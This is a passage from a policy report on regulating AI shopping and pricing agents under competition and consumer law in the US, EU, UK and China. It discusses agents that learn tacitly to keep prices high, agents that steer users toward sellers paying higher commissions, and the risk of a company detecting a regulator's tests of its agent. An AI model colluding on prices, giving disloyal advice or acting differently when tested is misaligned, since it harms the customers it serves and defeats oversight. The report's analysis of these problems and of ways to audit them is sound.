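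The proposal was aimed at some state AI laws as well as commercial steering. President Trump had ordered the FTC to address state laws that require companies to alter AI models' "truthful outputs", and the agency criticised Colorado's AI law when it announced the proposal. A policy statement only explains how an agency reads existing law, and a court may read it differently. *FTC Oversight Hearing (2026)*, a legal briefing on Ferguson's testimony to Congress in April, predicted another statement, on disclosing personalised prices.

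### The Digital Markets Act and its gap

The European Union's Digital Markets Act imposes duties on companies that the European Commission designates as gatekeepers for a particular service. A company normally qualifies if the service has at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU, and the company is worth at least €75 billion or has at least €7.5 billion in yearly EU revenue. The Act covers virtual assistants, so the Commission could designate a company that runs a popular AI assistant without a new law. Its first designations, in 2023, included Amazon's marketplace and Google's search engine but no virtual assistant.

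The Act bans parity clauses and stops gatekeepers from ranking their own services above competitors'. It does much less for someone who wants to use an outside agent to shop on Amazon. The duty to work with other companies' software covers operating systems and virtual assistants, not marketplaces. A marketplace must let customers pass on data about their own activity, continuously and for free. A shopper's agent could therefore collect a list of past purchases, but would have no clear right to make new ones.

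In January 2026 the European Commission opened proceedings to specify how Google must give rival AI services access to the Android features its own Gemini assistant uses. Access to a phone's screen and apps could matter a good deal for an agent that shops on a user's behalf.

The Commission is also using older competition law. In December 2025 it began investigating Meta for shutting rival AI assistants out of WhatsApp, and two months later it reached the preliminary view that this was illegal. In March Meta offered to let the rivals in for a fee. Meta was later on the other side of a similar dispute, when Amazon shut out Muse.

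The EU's planned Digital Fairness Act would update consumer law on manipulative website design, personalised offers and subscriptions that are hard to cancel. The European Commission could also use it to set duties for companies that run shopping agents. The Commission scheduled its proposal for the last quarter of 2026. The European Parliament and national governments would then have to agree on the text, which often takes two years or more.

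China's pricing rules apply to platforms whether or not they use AI agents. A platform may not force a seller to lower its prices by reducing the seller's visibility, and it may not secretly use customers' data to charge them different prices for the same thing under the same conditions. The first ban limits the power a marketplace gets from ranking its search results.

### RealPage and the American pricing laws

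RealPage sells software that recommends rents to American landlords. The Justice Department sued the company in 2024, alleging that competing landlords gave it private lease data and received recommendations based on one another's data. Each landlord could follow a recommendation that took its competitors into account, so landlords could keep rents high without meeting. RealPage denied wrongdoing and said landlords could reject its recommendations.

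Under the settlement the Justice Department filed in November 2025, RealPage may not use competitors' current private data to recommend a rent. It may train its models on their private data only if the data are at least a year old, and it must change features that discouraged landlords from lowering rents. A monitor checks that it complies. RealPage admitted no wrongdoing and paid the federal government no fine. The terms bind only RealPage, though other software companies can use them as a guide to what the department will accept.

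California's law, in force since January 1, 2026, covers every industry. It defines a common pricing algorithm as any method, used by two or more people, that relies on competitors' data to influence prices or other terms. The law bans using or distributing one as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, and bans coercing someone else into adopting the price it recommends. It also makes cases easier to bring, because plaintiffs don't have to allege facts suggesting that the companies could not have acted independently.

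Under California's definition, two freight brokers that rent the same AI agent could be using a common pricing algorithm even if the agent uses only published rates, because the definition covers public as well as private data. But sharing software is an offence only if there is also a conspiracy or coercion.

Under a New York disclosure law that took effect in November 2025, a business that uses a customer's personal data to set a price must display the sentence "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data." The law does not limit what the business may charge. A separate New York law bans software that coordinates rents among landlords, but it covers only housing.

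None of these laws clearly covers independent agents that learn not to undercut each other. In the earlier example, two brokers each charge $20 a deal. Customers pay the same in every row of the table, but how the law treats the brokers depends on how they arrived at that price.

| How both came to charge $20 | US federal law | California's law | UK law |
|---|---|---|---|
| They agreed, and software carries out the agreement | Illegal | Illegal | Illegal |
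| They sent private prices to one pricing service | Illegal if a court finds an unlawful agreement | Illegal with a conspiracy or coercion | Can be illegal |
| Each one's agent learned that price cuts lead to retaliation | Generally legal | Generally legal | Generally legal, but the CMA may be able to intervene |

The CMA's *AI and collusion* (2026) gives a 2016 case as an example of the first kind. Two poster sellers agreed not to undercut each other on Amazon, then used pricing software to carry out the agreement. An investigation the CMA announced in March 2026 concerns the second kind. According to TLT's *CMA focus on AI and competition law*, hotels allegedly shared sensitive data through a pricing tool run by CoStar, and the CMA is investigating both the hotels and CoStar.

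For the third kind, the CMA can study a whole market and may be able to remedy coordination without showing that the companies agreed to anything, a power that American authorities largely lack. One remedy would be to limit how often agents change their prices, since Bichler and colleagues found in experiments that language models competed harder when they acted less often and had less data.

Experience with petrol stations suggests caution. Since 2001, Western Australia has required stations to hold each price for 24 hours, and it publishes all the prices. In *Learning to Coordinate* (2019), the economists David Byrne and Nicolas de Roos found that stations in Perth gradually learned to raise prices together, with BP leading. Seeing competitors' prices may have helped them coordinate more than the daily limit on price changes hindered them.

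### Disclosure and a duty of loyalty

Requiring an agent to disclose who pays it is the mildest policy. Customers can then discount its advice or choose another agent, but people often don't discount enough. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked people to estimate the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had a closer look. Some advisers earned more when the estimate was too high. Those who had to disclose this incentive exaggerated more, perhaps because they felt they had given fair warning, and the people they advised ended up with less money than those who weren't told about it.

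Disclosure may work better when software reads it. If agents had to publish their commissions in a standard format, a second agent could compare each recommendation with the commission it earned. A journalist or regulator could do the same for thousands of recommendations. Customers who never read the small print would still gain if the risk of bad publicity changed the agent's behaviour.

Holding AI companies to the duty of loyalty that human brokers owe their customers would go further, but such a duty is hard to enforce. Nobody can prove which hotel or insurance policy was best for a customer with vague preferences, so a court would struggle to tell disloyal advice from a reasonable judgement that turned out badly.

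A regulator could test whether commissions influence an AI agent's hotel recommendations without knowing which hotel is best. It could give the agent the same request 1,000 times, with hotel A paying the higher commission in half the tests and hotel B in the other half. If the agent recommended A 70% of the time when A paid more but only 40% when B did, the commission would be influencing its recommendations. No one can run this test on a human broker. The company could still cheat by detecting the tests, so the regulator would also need records of real recommendations.

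A strict duty might end some agents that are free to use, because commissions fund them. Charging every seller the same commission would preserve some of that income and remove most of the motive to steer users. But an agent might then ignore sellers that refused to pay.

### A right of entry for outside agents

Retailers currently decide for themselves how much access to give AI agents, and their policies differ, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (2026). The Perplexity ruling did not give agents a general right of access. A law could require dominant marketplaces to admit them, so that customers who start on Amazon could still compare prices.

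British law already provides some of the necessary powers. Greenberg Traurig's *AI and Consumer Markets* explains that a dominant platform that restricts rival agents could face a case for abusing its position, or special conduct requirements. Those requirements apply only to companies that the CMA has given "strategic market status". In October 2025 it gave Google that status in search, including its AI summaries and AI Mode but not the Gemini assistant.

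Amazon's strongest objection to allowing agents is that thieves can use them too. A fraudster with stolen passwords can use an agent to place orders in hundreds of accounts, and a legitimate but badly designed agent can leak passwords. Blocking agents does not solve this completely. Shahidi and colleagues point out that someone can launch an agent after logging in, then open another account if the platform bans the first.

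Open banking offers a possible compromise. Britain's largest banks must let registered companies read customers' accounts and start payments with the customer's consent. Those companies must meet security requirements and carry insurance or an equivalent guarantee. Regulators could likewise require a marketplace to admit every agent whose operator is registered and insured, but let it reject the rest. Registration would not stop every theft, but it would make it easier to find the company behind an agent and recover some of the money.

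Agents also raise websites' costs by opening far more pages than people do. Cloudflare, which manages traffic for websites, lets owners charge automated visitors for each page, and Shahidi and colleagues see this as a way to make agents pay for the load they cause. But a dominant marketplace could set the charge high enough to keep agents out. In the kettle example, Amazon lost $3.52 of its access charge when customers could compare prices, so it would have reason to charge agents at least that much. A regulator that gave agents a right of entry would probably also have to limit what marketplaces charge them.

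### Separating the agent from the marketplace

A company that supplies the buyer's agent and also owns a marketplace has a motive to favour that marketplace. Separate ownership would remove that motive. The American government wanted separate ownership for Google's advertising business, but the judge chose to open Google's tools to competitors instead.

Breaking up a company is slow and can raise prices. If a marketplace and an agent each faced little competition after a breakup, both could add a margin, as the AI supplier and its nine brokers did in the earlier example.

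Separation works better if at least one side has real competition. Businesses are also easier to keep apart before they merge their software and staff. But banning marketplaces from supplying agents at all would be a loss for shoppers who like having an assistant that knows the shop's stock and delivery times.

### Licences and merger control

A licence can require an AI broker to test its agent, hold insurance and name a responsible person. A regulator can then stop a bad broker from trading, whereas a customer can usually only sue. But each requirement adds to a broker's fixed costs.

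If each of the 18 AI brokers that rented their software had to spend another $150,000 a year on a licence, each broker's fixed costs would rise from $50,000 to $200,000. The market would then support only eight brokers, and the fee would rise from $12.40 to $24. Each remaining customer would pay $11.60 more, whether or not the licence prevented any bad deals.

Shahidi and colleagues warn that dominant firms may shape regulation to strengthen their own position. FTC Chair Ferguson questioned AI companies' sincerity in asking for more safety rules while also seeking exemptions from antitrust law, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*.

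The best reply is that bad deals also cost money. In the kitchen example, customers of the broker that skipped its checks lost an average of $40 a purchase. A licence that prevented those losses would be worth $11.60, but one that prevented a few mistaken hotel bookings probably would not. This favours strict licences for agents that handle large payments and light registration for those that compare prices. A regulator could also scale the insurance requirement to each broker's volume of business, so that a newcomer would not need the same cover as C.H. Robinson.

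Merger control helps preserve the number of competitors more directly, by stopping the largest ones from buying each other. It costs most small firms nothing, because authorities examine only larger deals. But authorities using the usual measures can miss concentration among suppliers. A merger between two of the nine brokers might look harmless, even though their shared supplier kept fees high. An authority would learn more by also asking who supplies the brokers' AI and how easily the brokers could switch.

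Companies can also combine without an ordinary takeover. In 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection, an AI company, and licensed its technology. The CMA decided that it could review the arrangement as a merger, then cleared it because it did not expect a substantial loss of competition. Authorities can therefore review some such deals, but they have no similar power over a broker that becomes dominant by winning customers one at a time. Blocking that growth would often deny customers lower fees, so it makes more sense to act if the broker later uses its position to keep competitors out.
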